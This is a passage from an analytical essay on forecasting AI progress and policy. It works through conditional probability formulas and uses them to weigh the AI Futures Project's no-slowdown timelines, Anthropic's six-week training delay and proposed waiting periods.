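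The institute also measured how much it could expect the answer to each question to change superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would fail to respond effectively. It scored 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.13% for a popular question about restrictions on computing power. These figures are rough because they come from only eight forecasters, but they are some evidence that questions combining an AI event with the human response are more informative.

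Conditional forecasts are hard to grade because if the condition never occurs, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. The questions on extinction in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) could also stay open until 2100. One partial solution is to use a condition that will soon be settled. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how different results from a trial of AI assistance for laboratory novices would change their estimates of biological risk. After the forecasters learned the results and saw each other's forecasts, their estimates moved much closer together. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, but the institute could compare how the forecasters changed their estimates with how they had said they would.

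### Where to spend effort

A planner can combine forecasts of capability and conduct in one formula. Let C be the arrival of a dangerous capability by some date and R a government restriction on AI models by the same date:

P(R) = P(C) × P(R|C) + P(not C) × P(R|not C)

P(R|C) is the chance of a restriction if the capability arrives, and P(R|not C) is the chance if it doesn't. Suppose a hospital that relies on an AI model to check its software thinks the capability has a 70% chance of arriving. It puts the chance of a restriction at 35% if the capability arrives and 5% otherwise. (These numbers are invented.) The overall chance is:

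0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 26%

The hospital can then see how much each estimate matters:

| Change | P(R) |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| P(C) rises from 0.7 to 0.9 | 32% |
| P(R\|C) rises from 0.35 to 0.6 | About 44% |

Part of the difference arises because one estimate rises by 20 points and the other by 25. But each point added to P(C) raises the result by only 0.3 points, the difference between 35% and 5%, while each point added to P(R|C) raises it by 0.7 points, the chance that the capability arrives. The hospital should therefore put more effort into forecasting how the government would respond, unless it is much less sure about the capability than about the response.

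The answer changes when the capability is less likely. If P(C) is 0.1, adding a percentage point to P(R|C) raises the result by 0.1 points, while adding one to P(C) still raises it by 0.3. The two effects are equal when P(C) is 0.3. A planner using these numbers would do better to study the technology while the capability looks unlikely and switch to studying governments as it becomes more likely.

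Two people can also use this kind of calculation to find out where they disagree, by each putting their own probabilities into the same formula, as *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests. The expert panel's forecast of government restrictions gave only overall probabilities, so it doesn't show whether its members disagreed about models or about politicians.

The formula does not represent causation. A government might impose the restriction before the capability arrives and thereby delay the capability. Some futures without the capability would then be ones where the restriction worked, which would make P(R|not C) higher than 5%. Also, a capability that arrives a week before the deadline leaves little time for a restriction. The hospital can deal with this by setting a later deadline for the restriction than for the capability.

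### When to rely on trends and when on incentives

For questions that close within about a year, a forecaster should usually start from the measured trend when predicting capabilities and from existing policy when predicting conduct. An error in the trend's estimated doubling time has less time to grow over such a short period, and most proposed laws fail to pass within it.

Longer forecasts depend more on the forecaster's model. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the arrival of an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports that improvements to the group's model moved its median date for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, more than new evidence did.

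Forecasts of "no change" also become less accurate over longer periods, so lasting incentives deserve more weight in long forecasts of conduct. In Bueno de Mesquita's comparison of political regimes, his model became more accurate than the "no change" forecast only after the first decade, though he built it with hindsight. American chip policy gives some further support, since the US government still aimed to keep the best AI from China after the diffusion rule ended.

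The number of people who can decide the outcome matters as much as the time allowed. When many companies can each produce a result, one company's change of mind has a limited effect. Meta stopped publishing its best models, yet open-weight models stayed only a few months behind the frontier because other companies kept publishing. When one person decides, as California's governor did on SB 1047, no one else's choice can offset theirs. A planner should then prepare for both outcomes, and a role-play between the main parties may be more useful than a formula.

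Forecasters should adjust a measured trend for an argument about incentives only if the argument explains what would make the trend speed up or slow down. Guesses about what labs would disclose made some of the 2025 survey's Cybench forecasts worse. By contrast, a claim that reinforcement learning will soon take up most of a lab's computing budget gives a reason to expect the trend to slow. When there is no trend, as with METR's test of whether models can design useful evaluations, forecasters have to rely on comparable cases and give a wide range. To forecast conduct, they can use a count of past events instead of a trend if the events are similar enough.

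Incentives are a better guide to the direction of a change than to its date. Hermle and Leicht correctly predicted that labs would weaken burdensome safety promises but gave no date, and the State of AI Report predicted a chip conflict but dated it too early. Trends do give dates, but for benchmarks these were often off by years. A legal deadline, such as California's for signing or vetoing bills, is often the best evidence of when an official decision will come.

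### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published forecasts that depend on an assumption about conduct. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, Lifland and colleagues all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

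The group used several methods to estimate when the AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI handles gave late 2027. Self-reported productivity gains pointed to mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its main model that matched METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress, the median was February 2027. These dates span more than a year, and none of the methods accounts for the chance that labs or governments will intervene.

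This omission matters under the rules above because a few labs control the leading research, and governments can restrict all of them at once. Suppose the AI researcher has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. The overall probability is then 65% if a slowdown has a 10% chance of happening, and 50% if it has a 40% chance. A planner who overlooked the forecast's no-slowdown condition would use 70% in both cases.

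Lifland and colleagues also call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If their forecast helps bring about a pause, its stated condition won't be met and nobody will be able to grade it. People could also disagree about whether Anthropic's six-week training delay, announced 20 days after they published the forecast on 10 November, counts as "substantial".

### How much Anthropic's delay changes

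The same group's model suggests that the delay was too small to affect that condition. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research, so most of the work that leads to better models continued.

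Waiting periods have a larger effect in the model. Amodei proposed that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later models, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model separately to estimate how much waiting would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Lifland's median delay | Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence |
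|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | – |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60-day waiting period (60–90 days for Lifland) | About 2 months for AI research, 3.5–5 months for white-collar work | 126 days |

A waiting period applies to each new model, so its effects build up, but they are limited because researchers can keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates assume that labs keep the waiting period throughout the automation of AI research, which a voluntary experiment by one lab doesn't guarantee.

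Both sets of estimates come from the same model, so their rough agreement doesn't confirm that the model is right. The model had also failed to predict the speed-up that METR's November report implied. A similar error could easily turn two days into a week or two, but the error would have to be far larger for the delay to matter much to someone whose forecast range for these capabilities covers several years.

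The delay may matter more to the race between the labs. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because a delay can greatly shrink one company's lead while hardly changing when the technology arrives.

In forecasts of when dangerous capabilities will arrive, rules that bind every lab deserve more attention than one lab's training schedule. Lifland's figures imply that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the automation of white-collar work by around four months. Even a 10% chance of such a rule adds about 12 days to the expected date, several times the estimated effect of the delay Anthropic has announced.
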